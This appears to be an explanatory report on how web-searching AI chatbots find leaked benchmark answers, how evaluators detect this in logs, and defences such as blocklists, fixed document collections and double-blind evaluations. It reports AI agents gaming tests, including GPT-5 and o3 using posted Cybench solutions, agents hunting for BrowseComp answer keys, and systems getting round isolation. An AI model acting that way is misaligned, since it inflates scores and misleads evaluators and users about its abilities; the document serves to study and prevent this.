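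## How can one tell that an answer was looked up?

Looking up an answer leaves a trace in the run, whereas recalling a memorised one does not, so researchers who test for memorisation have to get the model to reproduce the benchmark's text. The search log for a question lists the system's queries, the addresses returned, the pages opened and, for some agents, the system's reasoning. An evaluator can compare the addresses with a list, compare the text of each page with the question, or have a language model or a person read the page. Each of these checks is more reliable than the one before but takes more work.

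These methods all show what the system retrieved. To find out whether a retrieved answer changed the reply, an evaluator still has to block the page it came from and run the question again.

### Matching addresses

Han and colleagues checked Perplexity's agents with a few lines of code that look for both "huggingface" and a benchmark's name in each retrieved URL. The code looks for one spelling each of HLE and GPQA but three of SimpleQA, because uploaders may write it with a hyphen, an underscore or neither.

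Checking a page's address takes almost no time and doesn't need the page's text, so it works even after the page has disappeared. But it finds copies only where someone thought to look. A forum thread's address is often a number and a few words from its title, and a research paper's may be just a number, so the address may not show that the page contains exam questions. Wang and colleagues list the address of one paper that prints MedXpertQA questions, but they could add it only once they knew about the paper.

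A longer list of address patterns catches more copies of a benchmark, but also more unrelated pages. The list for MedMCQA covers all of Facebook, and the pattern "test" would also match "latest" unless the program looks for whole words. Across the six medical sets, 3,280 of the 6,803 questions had at least one matching address, but the agent retrieved the answer for only 618 of those, or 19%. The share ranged from 33% on MedMCQA to 2% on MedXpertQA. Even a real copy of a benchmark may not show the answer, because the questions and the key can be in separate files.

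Counting every matching address as a leaked answer would overstate the number of leaks about fivefold, so Wang and colleagues used a different method to find answers.

All 618 leaks were in runs that also had a matching address. This may be because the list was broad enough to miss very little. It may also be because Wang and colleagues treat a matching address as a precondition for the more serious kinds of leak. They acknowledge that sites outside their list may hold benchmark questions.

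### Comparing the page with the question

To detect the question's own wording on a page, Wang and colleagues look for the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page and the question share:

overlap = length of the longest shared stretch ÷ length of the question

Borgeaud and colleagues had measured leakage from RETRO's database in much the same way. Dividing by the length makes long and short questions comparable.

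Suppose the question about the vegan patient reads, without its options: "A 30-year-old woman has eaten a strict vegan diet for eight years without supplements. She has tiredness and tingling feet, and a blood test shows anaemia with enlarged red cells. Which vitamin does she most likely lack?" That is 37 words. (Software would normally count characters, but words are easier to follow.) The chatbot might retrieve any of these invented pages:

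| Page | Longest shared stretch | Overlap | Does it print this question's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashcard site, exact copy | 37 words | 1.00 | Yes |
| Homework site, exact copy with the answer behind a paywall | 37 words | 1.00 | No |
| Flashcard site, exact copy but with the American spelling "anemia" | 25 words | 0.68 | Yes |
| Flashcard site, reworded: "…her blood count shows anaemia with enlarged red cells. What is missing? B12" | 6 words | 0.16 | Yes |
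| Reference page: "A lack of vitamin B12 typically causes anaemia with enlarged red cells" | 5 words | 0.14 | No, but it teaches the fact |

One missing letter reduces the overlap by a third, though software can standardise the spelling first. Rewording is a much bigger problem, because the reworded flashcard contains the full answer but scores almost the same as the reference page. A cutoff low enough to catch it would also flag many ordinary medical pages.

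Short questions also cause false alarms. "Which of the following is the most common cause of blindness worldwide?" has 12 words, and the first ten could begin almost any medical question. A page with the same question about deafness would have an overlap of 0.83, which is higher than the overlap for the real copy with the American spelling.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator compares. Tongyi's agent reads a digest written by a second model, which may have paraphrased the page. An evaluator who has only the digest could miss an exact copy on the page.

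### Having a language model judge the page

The overlap can't distinguish the flashcard site from the homework site with the hidden answer, so Wang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to do so. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. The model was told to report a leak only if the text contained long verbatim passages from the question alongside the correct answer, as a flashcard or forum post would. It had to treat everything else as legitimate, including reference material that one could use to work out the answer.

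A judge that follows these instructions will still miss the reworded flashcard, or a translated copy, because neither contains a long verbatim passage. A language model could probably recognise many such copies with looser instructions, but it would then also flag more practice questions that merely resemble the original. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter rule, so their counts probably leave out reworded leaks.

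They measured the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real leaks, and its *recall*, the share of real leaks that it flags. Neither is enough alone, because a judge could get perfect recall by flagging every page, or perfect precision by flagging only a single blatant leak.

On MedQA, people checked the 39 turns that the judge had flagged. The paper gives the precision as 94.85% in the main text and 94.87% in a table. The second figure matches 37 correct flags out of 39, so two were apparently false alarms. Nobody checked the unflagged turns, so the judge's recall on MedQA is unknown.

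On Medbullets, people annotated the first 160 questions, whether or not the judge had flagged them. The judge's precision was 100% and its recall was 83.3%. It flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets, so it must have caught either five of six leaks or ten of twelve. With only one or two misses in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be 60%, or close to 100%.

These rates can be used to correct a count of leaks:

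real leaks ≈ flagged leaks × precision ÷ recall

On MedMCQA, the judge found leaked answers for 507 questions. If it was as accurate there as on the two sets that people checked, the real number would be about 580, or 28% of the questions instead of 24%. This estimate is rough because the accuracy rates come from other benchmarks and are measured per turn instead of per question.

The judge cost $221 to run, more than half of the $384 that Wang and colleagues spent running Tongyi's agent. Evaluators therefore have a reason to try cheaper checks first.

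### Combining the checks

Han and colleagues recommend combining a filter for web addresses, a search for the question's exact text, and a review of the logs by language models and people. How many leaks these checks catch depends on how an evaluator combines them. Suppose an address list catches 90% of leaks, a language model judge catches 83%, and they miss leaks independently. If the judge reads only the pages that the list flags, together they catch about 75%. If both check every page and a person reads whatever either one flags, they catch about 98%, but the person has many more false alarms to read.

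Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations that test AI systems, recommend the parallel arrangement in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They suggest paying most attention to cases where the methods disagree. They also advise making the judge cite the passage it relies on, because language models sometimes report text that isn't there. Wang and colleagues ask their judge for its reasoning but not for a quotation.

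The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has built a system that reviews whole logs instead of single pages. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models review each log. They get a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, its reasons, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them. CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5.

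CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, such as ones that flag every internet search, and tightening the rules after reading the false alarms. This is sensible because a person can discard false alarms but won't see cases that no reviewer flags. CAISI also found that reviewers became much more reliable when given the intended solution, which for an exam question would be the answer and an explanation of how to reach it.

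CAISI's review included Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the solver has to find a secret string. The reviewers found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used solutions posted online, and one in which o3 had. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. Across the benchmarks CAISI reviewed, attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, so counting attempts would greatly overstate the effect on scores.

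### Why a person has to read the hits

An automatic scan for leaked test material can raise many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can build AI agents for business tasks. The models worked in a closed environment rather than on the open web, but the researchers still had to make sure that no test material had reached them. They searched the files, the model's calls and the event log for suspicious strings, and deliberately set the scan to flag too much. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, but a person who read them in context found no real leaks.

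One phrase the scan flagged was "ground truth", which the models had used for practice cases they had invented. In the BrowseComp logs that Pang and colleagues studied, an agent used the same phrase when it was looking for the benchmark's answer. Telling the two uses apart requires reading the surrounding text.

A search for telltale words can also miss cases. Dubois and colleagues describe an analysis of models that had refused to complete hacking tasks. They scanned the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals, but when they read the logs, they found clear refusals that used none of those words. Similarly, a scan for "benchmark" or "dataset" would miss an agent that copied an answer without comment.

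Reading the flagged logs removes false alarms, but it can't find lookups that the detector missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how an earlier Claude model reviewed all the logs from HLE with web access, and people then read every log it flagged and counted the confirmed lookups as wrong answers. Anthropic later ran an improved detector, which found three more lookups, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. The improved detector also found three more in the best single-agent run on BrowseComp, where the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

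These corrections are tiny, but the first reviewers could not have made them because they checked only the flagged logs. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading a sample of unflagged logs as well. They also suggest looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. An agent that solves a very hard HLE question after one search may have found the answer key or already known the answer. CAISI gives much the same advice on log review, but this isn't independent support, because *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI contributed some of its practices to the paper by Dubois and colleagues.

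Even when a lookup is confirmed, the model might have answered correctly without it. In another BrowseComp test, with several copies of Claude working together, the improved detector flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and ran those questions again, and Claude still got 8 right.

### Research or lookup?

Even a person who reads the whole page needs a rule for deciding what counts as looking up the answer. Han and colleagues require the material to derive from the test. The judge used by Wang and colleagues checks whether the question's wording appears beside its answer. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when a system gets information that it wasn't meant to have during the test and that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. For a medical exam, that situation might be a doctor with a patient. The doctor can open a haematology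 textbook, but can't look up a page that gives the answer for that patient.

The table applies the three rules to the vegan patient.

| Page | Does it derive from the test? | Does it have the exact question beside its answer? | Is it beyond what a doctor could look up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematology reference page | No | No | No |
| Practice question about a similar patient | No | No | No |
| Reworded copy of the question with its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
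| Exam-preparation page with the same question and answer, older than the benchmark | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published case report that the examiner adapted | No | Usually not | Arguable |

CAISI's rule seems the best of the three for exams because it catches both the reworded copy and the older page. It is also the hardest to automate, since someone has to decide what the real situation would allow. The case report is hard to judge because doctors read case reports all the time, but not one that tells them how their own patient's case turned out. The PubMed abstracts that Valyu's agent found raise a similar problem.

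One possible test is whether the page would still be useful if the examiner replaced the vegan patient with the man who lacks folate. The haematology page would be, unlike the flashcard. A case report that explains how doctors reached the diagnosis might help with both patients, which is a reason to treat it as research.

Evaluators can avoid some of these arguments by writing the rule down before the test. In CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through a known software flaw. CAISI had told them not to look up additional details of the flaw, but it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable, as human researchers often do this. Its new rule allows the download but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code. CAISI found that clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its log reviewers. A rule for a medical exam might allow textbooks,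 guidelines and case reports, but forbid any page that contains the exam question, reworded or not.

### When a company shows only answers and links

Users of a commercial chatbot usually see its answer and some links, but not the full log. Wang and colleagues had little more information than this when they checked the pages that the three commercial agents had visited. Anyone can do the same on a small scale by opening each link, searching for a distinctive phrase from the question, and checking whether the answer is next to it.

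If the answer is on a page the chatbot cited, that's good evidence that the chatbot had it available. Not finding it there is much weaker evidence that the chatbot didn't, because the chatbot may have read pages it didn't cite, or seen the answer in a search snippet without opening the page. The page may also have changed since the test, though an archived copy from around the same date can help. The 60% leak rate that Wang and colleagues found for Gemini on MedQA is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

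Cost limits these checks too. Wang and colleagues spent $200 on Gemini for a sample of at most 200 questions, while running Tongyi's agent on all 6,803 questions cost $384. An outsider can usually test only a small sample, which may contain no leaks even if the system finds some answers elsewhere in the benchmark.

If there are no links either, a copied mistake can be a clue. Suppose a popular flashcard site wrongly says that the vegan patient lacks folate. A chatbot that explains the signs of B12 deficiency and then answers "folate" may well have taken its answer from that site. One such case could be an ordinary error, but several that match the site's wrong answers would be hard to explain otherwise. Even then, the chatbot could have learned those answers in training, so an outsider would need to repeat the questions with search off to see whether the mistakes remain.

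Outsiders can check for looked-up answers much more thoroughly when they have complete logs. The programming benchmark SWE-bench publishes logs for the systems in its public ranking. According to CAISI, users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's stored history, and people outside the companies then used those logs to assess how much this had affected the ranking.

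## Can the leak be closed?

Evaluators can detect looked-up answers by reading the logs, but this doesn't stop the chatbot from looking them up. To prevent that, they can make the answer key harder to find, restrict what the search tool returns, use new or secret questions, or replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. All of these help, but none blocks every way of finding the answers, and the stricter ones also block pages the chatbot could fairly use.

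### Marking and locking the file

A canary string is easy to add, but it keeps the file out of a chatbot's search results only if the evaluator's search tool rejects every page that contains the string. Han and colleagues point out that the string is useful only if everyone who passes the dataset on keeps it, and some uploaders of HLE and GPQA had not. Exam questions that students type into flashcard sites also lack the string, because the exam itself had none.

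A gated download makes people ask for access or accept conditions before they get the file. This takes honest researchers a little time and prevents casual copying. But a single open re-upload removes this protection, as happened with HLE and GPQA. The organisers can ask websites to take such copies down, but only after someone has noticed them.

### Blocking sites

A blocklist works even when the people hosting the copies won't cooperate, but the evaluator has to control the search tool, and outsiders often can't. Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents for their blocking test for this reason. Blocking Hugging Face cut the agents' accuracy on the leaked questions.

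A longer blocklist catches more copies of the leaked answers but also blocks ordinary research. If Wang and colleagues had used their web address patterns for medical leaks as a blocklist, they would have removed pages from almost half of the runs, mostly ones without a leaked answer.

Pang and colleagues tested a broader filter on several agents in October 2026. Their project, Glasseek, includes a search agent of their own and a set of rules that other evaluators can add to their test software. The rules apply at three points:

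- **Queries.** The filter looks for words that identify a benchmark and for known sources of leaks.
- **Search results.** It applies the same checks to what the search engine returns.
- **Page requests.** It blocks sites and paths known to host benchmarks, such as Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, and any address that contains a benchmark's name.

They also restrict which files the agent can open on the computer it runs on, in case the answers are there.

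For the question about the vegan patient, these rules should block a query such as "MedQA vegan patient answer" and remove a Hugging Face copy from the results. A query that repeats the question's wording would still get through, and so would a flashcard page, unless someone had added that site to the list.

### What the filter did to five agents

Pang and colleagues first let five agents search without the filter. They used text patterns to flag searches and page requests aimed at benchmark material, then had a language model check whether the returned text closely matched the question. They counted a run as leaked only if both checks were positive, although they describe the resulting rate as the share of runs that *attempted* to reach such material. They then measured accuracy with the defences on.

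| Agent | All questions, no defences | All questions, with defences | Overall drop (points) | Leakage rate | Leaked questions, no defences | Leaked questions, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% | 65.9% | 2.7 | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% | 70.8% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% |
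| Apodex-mini | 64.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Glasseeker-9B (their own) | 61.6% | 61.6% | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The percentages are consistent with a full run of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Agents-A1 had about 142 leaked questions and got 130 right without the defences but only 66 with them, a loss of 64 that accounts for its whole 5.1-point drop. Apodex-mini had about 42 leaked questions and lost only two correct answers, so apparently it either could answer most of the others without the benchmark material or found the answers somewhere the filter didn't cover.

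In every row, the overall drop is close to the leakage rate multiplied by the loss on the leaked questions. A full second run would normally also change some of the other results by chance, so Pang and colleagues probably reran only the leaked questions and kept the other results. If so, the table doesn't show how much the filter lowers scores on clean questions, where an agent might have needed a GitHub page for ordinary research. Chance may also explain the small drops, but it can't plausibly explain why Agents-A1 lost 64 answers, though some of those losses could come from useful pages that the filter blocked.

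Pang and colleagues conclude that their safeguards "virtually eliminate such leakage", but the table doesn't show this because it gives no leakage rate with the safeguards on. One of their agents had found its answer in a conference paper, and a paper like that could pass the filter if neither its web address nor the search result mentioned a benchmark.

They also rank their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, under these rules. The other five agents keep the same order with and without the defences, but Glasseeker-9B moves from last place to above Agents-A1. It scored 61.6% with up to five attempts, starting afresh each time it used up 500 turns without answering. On the first attempt alone it scored 54.5%, which would put it last again unless Agents-A1's score also depends on restarts.

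The comparison with big companies' models is weaker still. Pang and colleagues report that Glasseeker-9B beat Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp, 61.6% to 59.2%, but the Gemini score comes from an earlier report, not from a test with their filter. The same is true of their scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both higher than Glasseeker's. They did run GLM-5.2 under their own rules, and it scored 66.0%.

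Filters of this kind don't affect what a model has memorised. When Pang and colleagues took away the web and local files, GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, while open models built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models averaged 1.5%. Two systems can therefore search under the same rules and still differ greatly in how much of the test they can answer from memory.

### Searching only old pages

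A date filter allows only pages from before the benchmark's release, so it doesn't need a list of sites. Perplexity's agents kept much of their gain from search under such a filter, so it harms ordinary research less than switching search off does.

But the filter depends on the date recorded for each page. It can miss pages without a date, and a forum thread from 2019 may keep its old date after someone adds an answer in 2025.

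A date filter set to the day before the release of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, still leaves many of its questions available, because they were already on exam-preparation sites. Moving the cut-off back far enough to exclude those pages would also exclude years of medical research and updated guidelines.

### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

An evaluator can avoid the problem of unreliable dates by removing access to the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents that every agent searches.

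The team started from the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download all the pages it cited. Student annotators checked the remaining 1,005 by marking the passage that supported each clue. If evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed. The labelling took 14 students more than 400 hours, or about half an hour for each question kept.

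A collection with only the right pages would make searching too easy, so the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, sent those to Google, and saved the results as distractors. The average question has about six supporting documents and 76 distractors. To check that the supporting documents were sufficient, the team gave them all directly to GPT-4.1, which answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. People reviewed its mistakes and confirmed that the documents contained the information it needed.

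Chen and colleagues could now change the search method while keeping the model and the documents the same. The table shows five of the models they tested with two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares numerical representations of the meaning of the query and the documents.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
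| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

The better search method added between 10 and 21 points. It also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points with BM25 but trailed it by 6.8 points with the better method. These effects are larger than most estimates of score inflation from leaked answers. So when two chatbots search the live web with their own search engines, one may score higher because its engine is better, even if neither finds a leaked answer.

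A fixed collection gives every agent the same pages, whether it takes the test now or in two years. Its builders can also search the whole collection for copies of the test. They need to do this carefully, since the documents come from the live web, and RETRO's developers found that overlapping text remained after their own clean-up.

In exchange, the agents lose much of what real search involves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leaves out interactive pages, multimedia and PDFs not converted to text. In the main tests, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The agents choose among about 100,000 pages gathered for these questions, instead of having to find a useful site on the web. Because o3 proposed the first set of supporting pages, the collection may also favour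 pages that o3 finds easily.

GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, between its two scores in the table, so the collection isn't simply an easier version of the web. But many of the 436 questions that the team dropped had evidence that was hard to gather, so the remaining set may be easier than the original.

It also doesn't stop models from answering from memory. Chen and colleagues say GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp, since they score high without search. Broad knowledge could also explain their scores, as with the other models that answered BrowseComp questions from memory.

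For a medical exam, researchers could build a collection of textbooks and guidelines that includes the haematology page but no flashcards. They could then fairly compare how well models find and use medical evidence, but patients and doctors still wouldn't learn how a commercial chatbot performs with its usual search engine.

### New questions and secret ones

When questions are new, like those in LiveBrowseComp, a chatbot can't find a copy of them online or remember an answer key. This lasts only until someone posts them, so the examiners have to keep writing more. Each new set may also be harder or easier than the last, which makes it difficult to compare chatbots tested in different years.

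Examiners can keep a private test set and publish only the scores. The organisations behind the US medical licensing exam protect their live questions this way. Outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the test. Testing a commercial model also normally means sending the questions to the company in readable form, and if the chatbot searches for a question's wording, that wording goes to a search engine as well.

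In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that even a test set kept perfectly private solves only one of five problems. They order the problems so that the main remedy for each one does not fix the next. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What gives the answer away | Example | What it survives | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in training data | The vegan patient's question with "Answer: B" | | Holding the question back |
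| Derivative | The question's source, in training data | The case report that the examiner adapted | Holding the question back | Checking where questions come from, or requiring several sources at once |
| Temporal | A later outcome, in training data | The model has read the results of a trial that it is asked to predict | Checking the sources, which are older than the outcome | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
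| Distributional | A familiar pattern | So many questions pair "vegan" with B12 that the model ignores the symptoms | Writing a new question on the old pattern | Changing details and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | Material obtained during the test | The flashcard page | Every precaution with the training data | Isolating the system, cleaning its environment and reading its logs |

### Does a private set close only the first?

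The claim holds for the three types in the middle of the table. Hiding the question about the vegan patient doesn't remove the case report from the training data, hide the results of a published trial, or stop a model from relying on the word "vegan".

However, these types aren't always a fault in an exam score. A model that learned about B12 deficiency from a textbook has the knowledge MMLU was meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by counting earlier access as contamination only if it lets the system earn the mark without the ability the score is supposed to show.

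Angulo and colleagues divide acquired contamination into answers already in the test environment, answers retrieved from the web, and cases in which the system gets past its isolation. They write that a held-out set is compromised "the moment it becomes reachable online", which implies that it is safe from retrieval until then. In an exam, a private set of newly written questions therefore closes the first two routes for as long as it stays private.

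Writing new questions is important because if the examiners took them from a practice site, the answers are already online, and keeping the benchmark file secret won't hide them. Keeping the answers off the web also doesn't help if the agent can open a file containing them on the computer where it runs. Isolating the agent can help, but capable systems have sometimes got round technical protections.

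Angulo and colleagues are more convincing when they say that acquired contamination is specific to a particular run. A chatbot may find a flashcard page in one run and miss it in the next because the evaluator has blocked the site. Benchmark makers therefore can't guarantee that a score is free of looked-up answers, and Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators fill in a disclosure form for each score.

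Their categories are still hard for other people to apply. Two outside readers judged how fully published evaluations described their precautions. On acquired contamination, the readers gave the same rating to only 55% of 29 documents. More than half of the remaining disagreements about this type were over whether it applied at all.

### The double-blind trial at Google DeepMind

A private question set is only private if the company being tested doesn't see it. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a way to arrange this in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind had previously relied on contracts and on systems that kept no record of the questions. In the new trial, the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google wasn't supposed to be able to see the questions.

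*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes running the test in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud provider shouldn't be able to read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which the company and the evaluator compare with the software they agreed to. The company then uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

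The 2026 trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety, not knowledge. AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed those questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. Both sides in the trial had private material to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used only public material.

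Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in that protection. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of that code or confirm that it used only permitted operations. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the proof of what it was running. The evaluators therefore still had to trust the company they were testing, though probably much less than if they had sent it the questions. Encryption required little extra computation, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

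The trial is meant to prevent direct contamination by keeping questions out of future training data. It doesn't test any defence against web search, though it could help indirectly, because questions that stay in the enclave are less likely to end up on a website. But the method relies on code that can't send data out, whereas a chatbot with live search has to send its queries to a search engine. Evaluators could avoid that conflict by replacing live search with a fixed collection of documents, kept in the enclave with the model and the questions.

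## When is the advantage unfair?

Every way of blocking posted answers has a drawback, so it matters whether finding those answers gives a chatbot an unfair advantage. That depends on what people think the score measures.

### Three kinds of exam

In a closed-book exam, the model can't search the web, so a good score is evidence of what it has learned and can work out alone, provided it hasn't memorised the answers.

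In an open-book exam, the chatbot can read a page on haematology but not a copy of the exam. Its score is then evidence of how well the model, the search engine and the pages it can reach together answer such questions, but not of how much the model contributed. GPT-5, for instance, scored 14 points higher on the same saved documents when it used a better search method.

Web search makes a benchmark an open-book exam, and when the benchmark is public, the material the chatbot can consult may include the answer key. If the chatbot finds a question in the key, a correct reply shows only that it can recognise the question and copy the answer. On the other questions, it is still taking an ordinary open-book exam. The total score combines both kinds of question, and nobody can separate them without the search logs. Evaluators who turn on search usually mean to give an open-book exam and may not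 realise that the chatbot can find the key.

Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is roughly whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct, such as medical reasoning, can't be measured directly the way height can. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing being tested. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

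Bean and colleagues also describe a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a chatbot copies an answer from a flashcard, its mark on that question is no evidence of how well it would do on the rest of the set.

### Does a copied answer deserve the mark?

People use chatbots to get answers and rarely mind if someone else worked them out first. This is a convincing reason to count copied answers when the user is a student stuck on a published practice question, because the flashcard page is exactly what the student needs. It is much less convincing when the user is a doctor, because the answers for the doctor's patients aren't online. An exam score that includes marks from flashcards will overstate how well the chatbot would do with those patients.

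The opposite view is that copying answers invalidates any claim about reasoning. Wang and colleagues write that once an agent retrieves a question with its answer, the evaluation becomes "fundamentally invalid". That seems right for the retrieved question, but the other questions still count. Tongyi's agent found the answers to 34 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, and leaving those out lowers its score only from 91.3% to 91.1%. The objection is stronger for MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

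Even without the copied answers, the score doesn't measure only reasoning, because in any open-book exam a chatbot may read the relevant fact on a reference page and need very little reasoning to use it.

Han and colleagues object to the choice of test. They call conventional benchmarks such as HLE "fundamentally unsuitable" for systems that search, for three reasons:

- The people who write the questions mostly want to test reasoning about something new.
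- The questions don't necessarily need recent or well-hidden information. All of SimpleQA, for example, is answerable from what people knew by the end of 2023.
- The scoring takes no account of how well a system searches.

They recommend tests of information-seeking instead, such as BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2, because people mainly use search agents to find current information and research topics in depth.

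According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, HLE's organisers required contributors to write "non-searchable" questions so that models couldn't rely on simple retrieval. Evaluators who run HLE with search on are therefore using it to test something the organisers tried to exclude.

Still, "fundamentally unsuitable" goes too far. Search raised the scores of Perplexity's agents a lot on HLE and SimpleQA even when they could read only pages from before the benchmarks' release, so ordinary research can raise these scores. Doctors can also look things up, so an exam with search allowed is a sensible test of a medical chatbot if the chatbot can't find the answer key. Switching to BrowseComp wouldn't solve that problem, since agents have found its answers too. The argument's strongest point is that a higher HLE score alone doesn't show whether a search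 agent searched better, reasoned better or found more of the answer key.

### An advantage that carries over

Suppose three invented chatbots, Alder, Birch and Cedar, take a public medical exam of 200 questions with search on. They then take 200 unpublished questions of the same kind and difficulty.

Alder and Birch are equally able, and each gets 70% of the new questions right. Birch's search engine also indexes a site with the answers to 30 of the public questions. Birch would have got 21 of those right anyway, but with the site it gets all 30. Cedar uses the same model as Alder, but its search engine covers more medical journals, which earns it nine extra marks on either exam.

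| Chatbot | What its search engine adds | Public exam | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Nothing special | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Birch | Answers to 30 of the public questions | 149 (74.5%) | 140 (70%) |
| Cedar | More medical journals | 149 (74.5%) | 149 (74.5%) |

Birch and Cedar have the same lead over Alder on the public exam, but only Cedar has a lead on the unpublished questions, where Birch's disappears. The ranking of Alder and Birch could even reverse. If Alder were slightly better than Birch and scored 72% on both exams, Birch would beat it by 2.5 points on the public exam and lose to it by 2 points on the unpublished one.

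This suggests a criterion: an advantage is unfair when it does not carry over to the questions that the score is taken to stand for. The unfair part can be written as a subtraction:

unfair part = lead on the public exam − lead on new questions of the same kind

This is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 points for Birch and 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 points for Cedar. A real test would need far more than 200 questions to detect a 4.5-point difference, because a chatbot that truly gets 70% right will often score anywhere from 64% to 76% on 200 questions.

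Wang and colleagues likewise expect an agent that relies on leaked answers to do poorly on questions that aren't on the web. That is plausible, but they tested agents only on public benchmarks, so they didn't measure whether performance drops.

Birch's lead is unfair if its maker says it shows that Birch knows more medicine than Alder. The same would be true of a chatbot without search that had memorised the 30 answers. If the company says only that Birch is good at finding the answers to published practice questions, the lead may well be fair, because it could carry over to other published questions.

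It doesn't matter whether Birch went looking for the key. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has set it up. Although "exploiting" suggests some effort, an agent that comes across the flashcard while researching anaemia gets the same misleading mark as one that searched for the exam by name.

Evaluators without unpublished questions can compare results across exams, a weaker check that social scientists call convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that different tests of the same ability should agree to some degree. If Birch beats Alder on one widely copied exam but on no other medical exam, the lead is suspicious, though differences in the exams' topics and difficulty could also explain it.

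### Pages that are hard to classify

A page that explains the underlying fact is the easiest of the hard cases to judge. The haematology page would also help a model answer questions about other patients, so its benefit is fair in an open-book exam. The benefit would be unfair only if someone presented the score as evidence of what the model knows without the web.

It is harder to judge whether an agent gains an unfair advantage by finding the article that an examiner used to write a question. Wang and colleagues treat this as a form of leakage because the article can narrow the search so much. By the carry-over criterion, the answer depends on where the other questions come from. If examiners write all of them from published articles, an agent that is good at finding those articles will also do well on new questions, as Valyu's agent presumably would on new questions from PubMed abstracts.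 But this skill wouldn't help a doctor whose patient has never appeared in an article, or help with the HLE questions that contributors based on their own laboratory experience, which may have no published source.

Using an almost identical question from an older exam can also be fair or unfair, depending on what the agent learns from it. Suppose the agent finds a question about a 45-year-old vegan man with tingling feet and enlarged red cells, along with the answer "B12". If it learns from the explanation why the tingling matters, it can apply this to new patients, which it can't do if it merely matches "vegan" to "B12". An evaluator can check which it did by changing details of the question so that the correct answer changes in some versions and stays the same in others.

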